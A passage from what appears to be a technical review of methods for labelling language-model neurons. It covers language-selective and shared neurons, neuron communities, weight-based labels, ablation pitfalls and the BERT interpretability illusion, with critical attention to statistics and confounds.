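Here f_k(v) is the height of the histogram for language k at value v. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. For each neuron, they split the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other was as small as possible. They selected the neurons whose groups overlapped least and assigned each to its smaller group, which could contain one, two or three of the seven languages.

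One study tested the selected neurons by replacing each neuron's value with its average on the other languages. It defined selectivity as the rise in prediction error on the neurons' own language divided by the rise on the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 2,972 single-language neurons had a selectivity of 273.7 on Wikipedia text, compared with 22.8 for 4,587 neurons chosen by LAPE. Shifting random neurons by equally large amounts raised the error by only 0.013, compared with 1.2 for the selected neurons, so the size of the shift does not explain the result.

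The ratio of 12 between the two scores exaggerates the difference. First, changing the single-language neurons raised the error on other languages by only about 0.006, and dividing by such a small number makes the score unstable. Second, replacing neurons' values with an average from other languages favors a method that selects neurons by how far those values differ. When the researchers set the neurons to zero instead, the two sets did about equally well. Averaged over the seven languages, the error on the neurons' own language rose by 0.37 for the new method and 0.41 for LAPE, although the new method used a third fewer neurons.

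The shared neurons are the more useful result for labelling. For the four most common groups of languages, the new method selected 465 shared neurons. A variant of LAPE that treats a neuron as shared if its activation rate passes a threshold in more than one language selected 1,329. The new method's neurons each had about seven times as much effect, on average, on the languages in their group.

| Group of languages | New method | Variant of LAPE |
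|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Japanese | 232 | 407 |
| French and Spanish | 129 | 467 |
| Indonesian and Vietnamese | 26 | 268 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese | 78 | 187 |

Only 27 neurons were specific to Chinese, and replacing them had almost no effect. Of the neurons associated with Chinese, 93.3% were shared with other languages. A study with only the labels "specific to Chinese" and "general" would have mislabelled nearly all of them. The researchers attribute the group of neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese to the characters the two languages have in common, which would make many of these neurons sensitive to written form rather than language. Shared characters can't fully explain the 78 neurons that also respond to Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet.

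Medical sub-types could form similar groups. For example, a neuron might respond to dosage and drug interactions but not to symptoms or side effects. Calling such a neuron selective or a generalist would be misleading, so the codebook needs a label for neurons that respond to more than one sub-type but not all.

### Neurons defined by what they don't respond to

Because the method assigns a neuron to the smaller group, 70% of the 188 English neurons it found in Llama 3.1 8B had a negative average on English text. The researchers conclude that these neurons carry information about English that LAPE misses.

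The values in this study are gate values, Swish(x · w_gate), and Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a neuron with a negative average is close to inactive on English. The 188 neurons averaged 0.69 on the other languages and 0.05 on English, so many of them could also be called neurons for non-English text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* had already described such neurons. The distinction matters in a medical study because a neuron that is active on symptoms, side effects and interactions but not on dosage could be labeled "dosage".

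In gated models, LAPE's results depend on whether it uses the gate value or the neuron's full activation, which is the product of the gate value and the other input. About half of the full activations are positive in every layer, so the activation rate is close to 0.5 for every language and LAPE can hardly distinguish between neurons. Selecting neurons by full activation instead of gate value reduced LAPE's selectivity from 22.8 to 4.5 and the new method's from 273.7 to 193.9. A researcher who reads the two poles separately should therefore count strong activations on each pole instead of using zero as the threshold.

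### Proportions of shared and exclusive neurons

*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* compares language-shared and language-exclusive neurons across 20 models and six languages. It defines a neuron as any row or column of a model's parameter matrices. A neuron counts as related to a language if removing it changes the model's output by more than a set amount on every test sentence in that language.

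Shared and exclusive neurons each made up roughly 0.3% of the total. The ratio of shared to exclusive rose with each generation of a model family, for example from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters. Within groups of similar models, the ratio's correlation with multilingual test scores averaged 0.92. But each group contains only a few models, and newer models improve in many ways at once, so the correlation doesn't show that shared neurons cause the better scores.

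The paper describes exclusive neurons as unique to one language, but its formula removes only the neurons shared by all six. A neuron related to five languages therefore counts as exclusive to each of the five. The definition of a shared neuron is also very strict, because the neuron must pass the test on all 1,000 sentences in all six languages. If a neuron that works across all six had an independent 10% chance in each language of narrowly failing on at least one sentence, only 53% of such neurons would qualify as shared, and the rest would count as exclusive. The rising ratio could mean that later models have more neurons that work across languages, or that such neurons have a more consistent effect from one sentence to the next.

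These proportions can't be compared with LAPE counts, because the two use different units, definitions of a response and cut-offs. Adding a seventh language could reduce the number of shared neurons but not increase it. Similarly, if a generalist must respond to every sub-type, a medical study with twelve sub-types will tend to find fewer generalists than one with three.

### Testing each neuron against many labels

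LAPE compares categories of one kind, so it can't show whether another kind of label would fit better. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* is an early example of a broader approach. The study took five existing versions of GPT-2, trained from different random starting points, and looked for neurons that responded to the same text in all of them. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met its standard. The researchers inspected many of these by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests.

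Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as "contains a digit", and measures how much of the variance in the neuron's activation the label explains:

score = 1 − [(1 − β) × variance on "no" tokens + β × variance on "yes" tokens] / total variance

where β is the share of "yes" tokens. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are in dosage questions. Ten of those 100 are the word "milligrams", treated here as one token, and it occurs nowhere else. A neuron has an activation of 4 at "milligrams" and 0 everywhere else. Its LAPE over the sub-types is 0, which suggests perfect selectivity for dosage. But the label "dosage question" explains only 9% of the variance, while the label "milligrams" explains all of it. A lexical label and a thematic label compete here on the same scale.

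The team used tests of this sort to find several families of neurons, including the unigram neurons of the first two layers. By shifting the labels by one token, they also found neurons that respond to the previous token, such as a comma. These were most common in layers 4 to 6. To find position neurons, they measured the mutual information between activation and position in the text, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. These neurons were concentrated in layers 0 to 2. Neurons for grammatical properties, such as plurals and negation, were spread throughout the network.

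The labels for context neurons came from the sections of the Pile and from topics that the researchers named by hand. One neuron responded to medical text, such as PubMed abstracts, and others to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Topics were much harder to label automatically than words, and the researchers acknowledge that they left many interpretable neurons unclassified. A study that tests many precise lexical labels but only a few rough thematic ones will probably find too many lexical neurons.

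The position and previous-token neurons are also easy to misread when prompts follow a template. If every prompt starts with the same phrase, a neuron that is active near the start of any text may appear to respond to that phrase. Putting an unrelated sentence before the prompt would distinguish the two cases. A previous-token neuron peaks one token after its trigger, so anyone who looks only at the token with the highest activation will mistake that token for the trigger.

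### Matched neurons in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search for matching neurons to language models from different families, with up to 30 billion parameters. To find these matches, which they call Rosetta neurons, they ran the same set of about 10 million tokens through two models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They kept a pair if each neuron was the other's closest match. Untrained networks produced very few pairs, so the procedure alone does not create them.

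The number of Rosetta neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total is about 40% as large.

To measure specialisation, the researchers took the top 20 examples for each Rosetta neuron in Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. They sorted the examples into code, mathematics, formal or scientific text, general prose, and conversation. A simple count would favour the categories with the most text, so they divided each category's share of the top examples by its share of the corpus. If code makes up 10% of the tokens and 25% of the top examples, its ratio is 2.5. Neurons with no preference should give a ratio of 1.

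The ratios for code and mathematics were higher in larger models, while those for general prose and conversation were lower. Other neurons showed no such shift. Because all the Pythia models had the same training data, greater exposure to code cannot explain the shift. The researchers attribute it to larger models' ability to dedicate neurons to rarer properties of text, which fits the earlier finding from small artificial models.

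These ratios describe a population of neurons and cannot be used to classify any one neuron. A ratio of 2.5 for code could mean that a quarter of the neurons have only code among their top examples, or that every neuron has five code examples out of 20. A researcher would need the distribution of ratios across neurons to distinguish these cases.

Dravid and colleagues also used a single neuron, which they had identified on the Pile as responding to JavaScript, to pick JavaScript functions from a separate collection of code in several programming languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected, was 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript in the Pile, but had no match in the other model, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. This neuron responded to web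 programming more broadly, although its top examples had looked like JavaScript.

The score of 0.98 is strong evidence that the first neuron is selective for JavaScript among the languages tested. It doesn't show what the neuron responds to, because programming languages differ in their keywords and punctuation. A neuron that responded to a few common JavaScript expressions could also score 0.98.

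### Cut-offs and chance

None of these measures has a natural boundary between selective and unselective neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* describes LAPE as "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". When Gurgurov and colleagues used the selected neurons to make a model answer in another language, the success rate rose steadily from 42% to 55% as they raised the cut-off from 1% to 5%. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, selectivity fell steadily as the cut-off admitted more neurons. Neither study found a point at which the selective neurons ran out. The selection rule also makes a large difference. When *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) counted every neuron whose activation stayed above zero throughout every sentence in a language, it obtained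 much larger sets that overlapped a lot between languages.

A percentage cut-off will also label some neurons "selective" when none are, because some neurons always have the lowest scores. Suppose a model has 300,000 neurons and none of them distinguishes dosage from symptoms. With 50 prompts for each, Cohen's d, the basis of the Sense Selectivity Index, has a standard error of about 0.2. The 3,000 neurons with the strongest apparent preference for dosage would then all have a d above roughly 0.46, and the highest would be about 0.9, which researchers usually consider a large effect. On new prompts, the average d of these 3,000 neurons would be close to zero.

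Significance tests have the same problem unless the researcher corrects for the number of neurons. At the usual 5% level, about 15,000 of these 300,000 neurons would pass by chance. A common correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons selected. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

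p ≤ 0.05 × rank / number of neurons

All neurons up to that rank pass. For 3,000 of the 300,000 neurons to pass, the 3,000th smallest p-value would have to be 0.0005 or lower.

Repeating the whole selection with sub-type labels shuffled by prompt gives a more direct estimate. Shuffling by token would wrongly treat tokens in the same prompt as independent. With very large corpora, such as the 100 million tokens per language that Tang and colleagues used, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the size of the preference matters more than the p-value.

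The researcher should also choose neurons using one set of prompts and measure their selectivity on another that differs in both templates and questions.

### When wording and category coincide

Better statistics can't fix a confounded corpus, as research on language neurons illustrates. Hindi text differs from English in script as well as vocabulary and grammar, so a neuron with a low LAPE and a preference for Hindi might respond to the language or just to the script.

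Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated the two by converting sentences from other scripts into Latin letters and selecting neurons with LAPE again. In Llama 3.2 1B, the neuron sets for the original and converted versions of a language usually had a Jaccard similarity (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) below 0.3. The converted text had almost no neurons in common with English, so the Latin alphabet alone was not responsible for the new selection. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect, and the similarity often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean.

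Many of the neurons that LAPE would label "Hindi" therefore seem to depend on Hindi in its usual script. The evidence is less clear-cut than the paper's term "near-disjoint" suggests, since two equally large sets with a similarity of 0.3 still share 46% of their neurons. A neuron that still responds to the converted text can also drop out of the selection because its LAPE moved slightly past the cut-off. To label individual neurons, a researcher would have to compare each neuron's activation rates on the two versions.

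A researcher can do something similar with prompts that combine every sub-type with every phrasing, by calculating LAPE once with the sub-types as categories and once with the phrasings. The table gives the results for invented neurons tested on four sub-types in four phrasings. Each neuron's activation rate is 0.40 where it responds and, for all but the generalist, 0.02 elsewhere.

| Neuron | LAPE over sub-types | LAPE over phrasings |
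|---|---|---|
| Sub-type selective | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Lexical-phrasing | 1.39 | 0.53 |
| Generalist | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Responds to one sub-type in one phrasing | 1.02 | 1.02 |

If each sub-type has its own phrasing, the two columns are calculated from the same groups of prompts, so they are equal for every neuron. A selective neuron and a phrasing neuron then both score 0.53 in each column, and no other statistic calculated from those prompts and labels can distinguish them.

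## What interventions and weights add to the label

Most of the methods described so far show when a neuron is active, but not how it affects the model's output. A neuron that is active on every dosage question might raise the probability of "mg", make the model more likely to mention a pharmacist, or have no measurable effect. A complete description therefore needs an input label for the text that activates the neuron and an output label for how the neuron changes the prediction. The labels "sub-type selective", "lexical-phrasing" and "generalist" are all input labels.

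Researchers can find a neuron's output label through an intervention, which means changing the neuron's activation and observing what happens, or by examining its weights.

### Two labels for one neuron

After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream, including what each neuron has added to it, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If u_t is the part of that matrix belonging to token t, and we ignore a final rescaling step, then

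direct effect on the score of token t = a × (w_out · u_t)

The neuron also has indirect effects, because later layers process what it has added.

A neuron's input and output weights can concern different subjects. Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron in Gemma 2 2B whose input weights match words about riding, such as "ride", "bike" and "horseback". Its output weights suppress "ride" and "bike" and promote "mother" and "father". Someone who knew only the input label might expect the neuron to make the model write more about riding.

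### Removing and amplifying neurons

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero or its average to show how much the model depends on the neuron for a given prompt. Amplification raises the activation, for example to a value the neuron exceeds on only 1% of texts, to show how the neuron can affect the output, even on prompts where it is normally inactive.

Researchers also often test whether a group of neurons is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. The group is necessary if removing it changes the prediction substantially, and sufficient if the prediction remains when they remove the other neurons instead. Neither property implies the other, because a necessary group may still depend on neurons outside it, and other neurons may be able to produce the same prediction as a sufficient group.

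A selective neuron may fail both tests. Its output weights may be small, later layers may cancel its contribution, or the researcher may have measured the wrong output. Removing it can even improve the output. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons selective for semantic roles, such as the agent, who performs an action. Removing the agent-selective neurons from medium-sized models raised the F1 score for identifying agents by 14.4%. The paper's explanation is that these neurons had come to interfere with the role they were selective for.

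An intervention cannot separate sub-type from phrasing if the prompts confound the two. If all the dosage prompts open with "How many", ablating a phrasing neuron could have the same effect as ablating a true dosage neuron. Researchers should therefore report the effect of the ablation for every combination of sub-type and phrasing.

### Finding groups of neurons that work together

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* applies these tests on a large scale. The researchers did not start from a theme. They ran ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text, through Llama 3.1 8B and looked for neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. The search had three steps:

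1. For each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron influenced the model's most likely next token, and kept the top five neurons in each layer. The estimate is |a × g|, where a is the activation and g is the change in the token's log probability per unit of activation. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a g of 0.1 scores 0.3.
2. They linked two neurons if both appeared among the top five much more often on the same prompts than their individual frequencies would predict.
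3. A clustering algorithm divided the resulting network into groups, which the paper calls communities. The researchers ran it at six levels of detail and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were influential on more than 20% of prompts.

They tested the groups on another ten million prompts, using KL divergence to measure how far an intervention moved the model's probabilities for the next token. If the model was certain of a word and an intervention halves that word's probability, the divergence is about 0.7. A group explained a prompt if, within some set of layers, it met three conditions:

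- Removing the group gave a divergence of at least 0.7 (necessity).
- Keeping the group and the always-on neurons, and removing every other MLP neuron in those layers, gave a divergence of at most 0.2 (sufficiency).
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones gave a divergence of at least 0.7.

The third condition matters because a group would pass the sufficiency test trivially in layers that the prediction did not need.

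The paper's main example is a group of neurons that, after "an", promotes words beginning with a vowel. The researchers tested six of these neurons, each in a different layer, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an".

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six in the group | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |
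| Six chosen at random | Close to 0 |

These six neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, were enough to preserve most of the predictions. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial".

The example also shows why a neuron needs two labels, one for its input and one for its output. Of the 20,339 prompts that the full group explained, 99.7% ended in the article "an". The group is lexical in its input, since it depends on one word whatever the subject, but grammatical in its output, since it favours any word that can follow "an".

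At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Some of these passes would happen by chance, because there were thousands of groups and many possible sets of layers. In a smaller run, the groups explained 9.94% of prompts, compared with 2.91% after the researchers randomly swapped neurons between groups in each layer.

That run also tested whether activation alone could identify the influential neurons. When the researchers picked the top five neurons by activation, ignoring g, the resulting groups explained 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. At least for this method, high activation at a token is therefore weak evidence that a neuron influenced the prediction.

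### Eight classes of function

The researchers asked a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, to classify 5,281 of the groups. For each group, it received up to 100 prompts that the group explained, with the studied model's main predictions before and after the group's removal. It chose among 23 detailed labels, which the researchers had combined into eight classes. The last column is each class's share of prompts divided by its share of groups, so a value above 1 means the groups in that class cover more prompts than average.

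| Class | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts | Relative breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% | 0.7 |
| Token suppression | 19.5% | 19.6% | 1.0 |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% | 2.1 |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% | 0.3 |
| Sub-word completion | 8.0% | 6.0% | 0.8 |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% | 0.8 |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% | 5.3 |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% | 0.5 |

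The number of groups of a given kind is a poor guide to how widely the model uses them. About 150 grammar groups cover five times as many prompts as about 475 topic groups, so the average grammar group covers roughly 16 times as many prompts as the average topic group. This is expected, since English has thousands of set phrases and specialised subjects but only a few rules of agreement, which apply in almost every sentence. All the shares refer only to the 5.7% of held-out prompts that the groups explained at the level of detail used for this classification, so the topic groups account for less than 0.2% of all prompts.

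The shares of groups do not apply to single neurons, because a neuron in a phrase group may also respond to other text. At each level of detail, the algorithm assigns a neuron to only one group, even if that neuron has several functions.

The classes also describe outputs. The instructions told gpt-5.6-terra to look at what changed in the predictions, "not at the topic of the text". One token-suppression group, for example, lowers the probability of the word "fraction". A coder who read only the prompts might find nothing in common among them and call the neurons polysemantic, although their effect on the output is always the same.

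The definitions also favour phrases over topics. "Common phrases" includes groups that select a word because the meaning of the sentence requires it, which is not a matter of phrasing. "Topic" applied only if no single word dominated the predictions and almost none of the other labels fitted. Different rules could move many groups from one class to the other. The researchers had reviewed 1,378 groups by hand, but they do not report how often the model's labels matched that review, and they warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

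The researchers measured and changed activations only at the last token of each prompt. This method would miss a neuron that responds to "ibuprofen" early in a question and affects the answer ten tokens later.

### Personality neurons and the gap between probe and output

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) took personality as the theme and the five traits of a standard questionnaire, such as extraversion and agreeableness, as its sub-types. They put each of the questionnaire's 60 statements, 12 per trait, in a prompt that asked Llama 3 8B Instruct to name the matching trait.

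For each neuron, they ranked the 60 statements by the neuron's value before the nonlinearity at the last token. For each trait, they then calculated the ranking's average precision, which is 1 if all 12 of that trait's statements come first. They counted the neurons with the highest average precision as selective for that trait.

To test these neurons, Harada and Hamada set the top 30% for a target trait to high values (the 99th percentile) and the top 30% for the correct trait to low values (the 1st percentile). They then used a probe trained on the model's internal activations to check whether the representation had moved towards the target, and the model's answer to check whether its behaviour had changed.

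Changing neurons in layer 16 alone made the probe predict the target trait in over 80% of cases for some traits, but the same kind of change had almost no effect on the model's answers. When the researchers changed neurons throughout the model, the answer switched to the target in up to about half of cases, and it often switched to extraversion when the target was another trait.

The probe result is partly built into the design. The probe takes its input from the residual stream just after the neurons add their output to it, and the researchers used the same 60 statements to train the probe and to choose the neurons. Setting thousands of neurons to values typical of extraversion is therefore likely to produce a vector that the probe classifies as extraversion.

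The results for the answers are harder to interpret because the paper reports no comparison with random neurons. Thirty percent of this model's neurons is about 138,000, and forcing so many to extreme values could push the model towards whichever trait name it produces most easily. This might explain the unwanted switches to extraversion. Setting an equal number of random neurons to their own extreme values would test this.

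The input label is also uncertain, because at the last token of these prompts the model is about to name a trait. A neuron that is active there for all 12 extraversion statements may respond to descriptions of outgoing people, or it may help produce the word "Extraversion". To distinguish these, the researchers could place the same statements in ordinary text that does not ask for a trait, or in prompts that ask for something else, such as the number of words.

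### Reading a label from the weights

Researchers can label a neuron from its weights, without running a corpus through the model to see what activates it. The simplest method compares the neuron's weight vector with each token's vector and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If the neuron is polysemantic, this list mixes several meanings or misses some of them.

To find a neuron's component directions, which they call vocabulary channels, Avrahamy and colleagues look for high kurtosis, which means that a few tokens have extreme scores while most are close to average. If z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary, then

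kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

The method turns the weight vector towards a direction with higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then hides the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times per vector. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97.1% of the channels' main tokens ranked below the top 200 in the original vector's list, so a researcher who read only those 200 would have missed them.

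This also gives separate labels for a neuron's positive and negative activations. Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B activates positively on technical text about negative and positive values, where it promotes the words "negative" and "positive". It activates negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", where it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait".

To check the input labels, the team had a language model write 40 sentences that matched each channel's description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more. Between 46% and 71% of the channels passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The test was fairly lenient, since a 5% significance level should pass only about 5% of useless descriptions.

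The team then combined the channels into descriptions of 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and compared them with descriptions based on top-activating examples. A language model was given a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a description won only if it was chosen both times. The new descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons against the strongest method based on examples alone, on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. On the top 100 texts, they were almost tied with a method that also used token lists, but they did better than that method further down the ranking.

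This supports the earlier concern that top-activating examples reveal little about moderate activations. But every text in the comparison activated the neuron, so descriptions were not penalized for also covering text that leaves it inactive. The new descriptions combine dozens of channels and may have done better partly because they are broader. A comparison that included near misses would show whether they are also precise.

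The method finds its channels without any text. But the language model that described them also received activating examples, so a corpus can still influence the wording of the label.

### Neurons that depend on the surrounding text

A token list suits a neuron that responds to the current word, but many thematic neurons respond to the surrounding text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used the weights and a single text to find hundreds of such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

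The attention block that supplies these neurons has 12 parts, called heads, and Gibson used six that spread their attention over many earlier tokens. A head's attention shares must add up to 1, so it divides each token's weight by a total for the whole text. For these six heads, the total varies fairly little between texts, so Gibson measured it on one "calibration text" and treated it as fixed. Each surrounding token then adds a fixed amount to the neuron's input, weighted by its position:

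contribution of the context ≈ Σ (weight of position i) × (amount for the token at position i)

Gibson used the model's weights to list the tokens that most raise or lower each neuron's input. For neuron 704, the top of the list includes "favour", "colour", "London" and "NHS", and the bottom includes "favor", "color", "Texas" and "baseball". Gibson describes the neuron as distinguishing Commonwealth from American English. It was inactive on the calibration text, so the label did not come from that text.

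The list also shows how hard it is to separate wording from theme, since the neuron's input rises both with "colour", which reflects spelling, and with "London", which reflects subject. An article about London in American spelling would combine positive and negative amounts. A researcher can use the formula to make a prediction for such an article, then check it by running the model.

On 1,000 web texts, the estimated contribution of the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95 with their actual contribution. The estimate was less accurate for text with an unusual share of common words such as "the". For a neuron that responds to religious text, it consistently underestimated the contribution on the Bible. The correlation covers only the input from these six heads, not the neuron's whole activation. Gibson also always used "the" as the current token.

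### What weights leave out

Gibson's method applies only to the first layer, and it does not work for models that encode position by rotating vectors, such as Llama. Avrahamy and colleagues' method covers deeper layers, but it can find only functions that correspond to tokens. They acknowledge that it misses neurons that regulate the model's confidence or track position. A neuron that responds to a sentence template, whatever words fill its slots, might also have no distinctive token list.

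Even a clear list does not show whether a label should be lexical or thematic. A neuron that lists "dose", "doses" and "dosage" could respond to those words or to the subject. Translations, such as the Spanish "hasta" beside "until" in one of neuron 9005's output channels, are better evidence of meaning. The weights also don't show how often a channel matters in ordinary text. They are most useful for suggesting test prompts that were not found in a corpus.

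### When interventions mislead

Ablation can give a neuron a value it never has in normal use. If a neuron's activation always lies between 2.5 and 3.5, setting it to zero disturbs the model a lot, and a fall in performance might reflect that disturbance rather than the loss of information. Replacing the activation with its average disturbs the model less, but the average can also be unusual. A neuron that is at 0 on half of all texts and at 6 on the rest has an average of 3, which it never reaches.

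A better choice is often to copy the activation from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence frame with a symptom in place of a dosage. Each neuron then has a realistic value, although the combination may still be unusual if the researcher changes many neurons at once. Combinations matter in the "an" example, where removing the six neurons disturbed the prediction more than removing almost all the neurons in those layers, possibly because the six normally offset the effects of the remaining neurons.

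Other neurons can also compensate for a missing one. Starting with only the six "an" neurons and the always-on neurons active in those layers, the researchers removed every combination of the six. Removing any single neuron left the mean divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six. Yet the most important neuron, when it was the only one of the six left, reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Someone who removed only one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. This doesn't happen in every group. Removing one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

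*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a systematic way to look for compensation. The researchers choose 12 candidate neurons and measure the effect Δ of changing each of the 4,096 possible subsets. Half of the candidates have the strongest measured effects on their own, and the rest come from a ranking by estimated effect, so that neurons that are weak alone still have a chance of inclusion. For any two neurons i and j, the interaction is

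I(i, j) = Δ(i and j together) − Δ(i alone) − Δ(j alone)

A value of zero means that the effects add up. For the two most important "an" neurons, removing either one adds at most about 0.01 to the divergence, but removing both adds 0.59, so the interaction is nearly 0.6. The design also identifies subsets that have the same effect but share no neurons, and tests the chosen neurons on rephrased prompts. If the effect disappears when the wording changes, the output label applies only to the original phrasing.

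No effect is meaningful without a comparison group. In Ait Hou and Hwa's study of word senses, for example, removing random neurons changed the predictions for one sense more than removing the neurons selective for it. The comparison neurons should come from the same layers as the neurons being tested, because layers differ in how sensitive they are to removal. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), removing neurons that recur across separately trained models did more damage than removing other neurons from the same layer, and the first layer was the most sensitive.

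To test a set of 20 supposed dosage neurons, a researcher could draw 1,000 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer and similar typical activations on dosage questions. The supposed dosage neurons pass if removing them harms answers about dosage more than removing nearly any of the random sets does. Neurons that matter for all text could also pass, so the researcher should also check whether removing the supposed dosage neurons harms dosage answers more than symptom answers, and by a wider margin than for nearly all of the random sets.

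## Whether a neuron keeps its label on other text

Someone who labels a neuron "dosage" after reading medical forum questions expects it to respond to dosage in hospital leaflets and novels too. The simplest check is to run the model on other text and read the neuron's top-activating examples there. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with four datasets in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* and found patterns that often changed completely from one dataset to the next.

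Their first example is neuron 221, in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. On questions from Quora, its top examples were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. On novels, they described a character taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A reader who saw only the Quora list could have chosen a thematic label (songs) or a lexical one ("What is the meaning of"), but neither fits the other two lists.

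### A blind comparison with random directions

The researchers used 624,712 sentences from Quora, online novels, a random sample of Wikipedia, and a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia passages. BERT adds a marker to the start of every sentence, and the vector for that marker after the last layer serves as a summary of the sentence. Each "neuron" in this study is one of that vector's 768 coordinates, not a neuron in an MLP block.

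For comparison, the researchers also ranked the sentences along random directions in the space of these 768 coordinates. There is no reason to expect these directions to have meanings of their own.

Two annotators read each list of ten sentences, which contained either the top ten for a coordinate, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from but not which kind of list they were reading. A pattern could be any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, including wording or length.

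| Type of list | Number of lists | Both found a pattern | Neither found one | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in the random sentences, so they were not simply inventing them. But they found as many patterns for random directions as for coordinates, and these were about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for coordinates and 6.9 for random directions. A clear pattern in a coordinate's top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the model uses that particular coordinate to represent the pattern.

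*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few lists, the true rates for coordinates and random directions could differ by about 20 percentage points either way. The gap between these two rates and the rate for random sentences is much too large to be chance.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four datasets, after merging descriptions with the same meaning. It is unclear which lists this average covers. Reading 25 coordinates on four datasets should produce 100 lists, but the paper's counts for the four datasets add up to only 25. The paper also records 204 readings by annotators, 30 more than needed to read all 87 lists twice, so the main results may omit some lists.

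### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which dataset it came from. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different region of BERT's vector space in each dataset.

A changed pattern doesn't always mean that the first label was wrong. Suppose a neuron responds only to dosage, and a researcher runs it on novels that never mention the subject. The ten passages that activate it most may be about people measuring flour, but they activate it only a fraction as much as text about dosage does. Someone who reads the passages without checking the activations will report a new meaning for the neuron.

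This may explain part of the BERT result. For each coordinate, the researchers compared the ranges of the top ten activations between each pair of datasets, and the ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one dataset had higher activations than any of the ten from the other. The paper does not report whether patterns changed less often when the ranges overlapped.

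The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If a question about a song lyric happens to lie furthest along some direction, other questions about lyrics will probably lie nearly as far along it. The questions furthest along the direction will then share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with songs.

To test this, the researchers measured how closely the top ten sentences resembled one another, and how closely each resembled its nearest neighbours in the dataset. They then scored the overlap between the two distributions of similarity from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004) and supports the explanation, but both scores are too low to establish the paper's stronger claim that patterns come mainly from such clusters.

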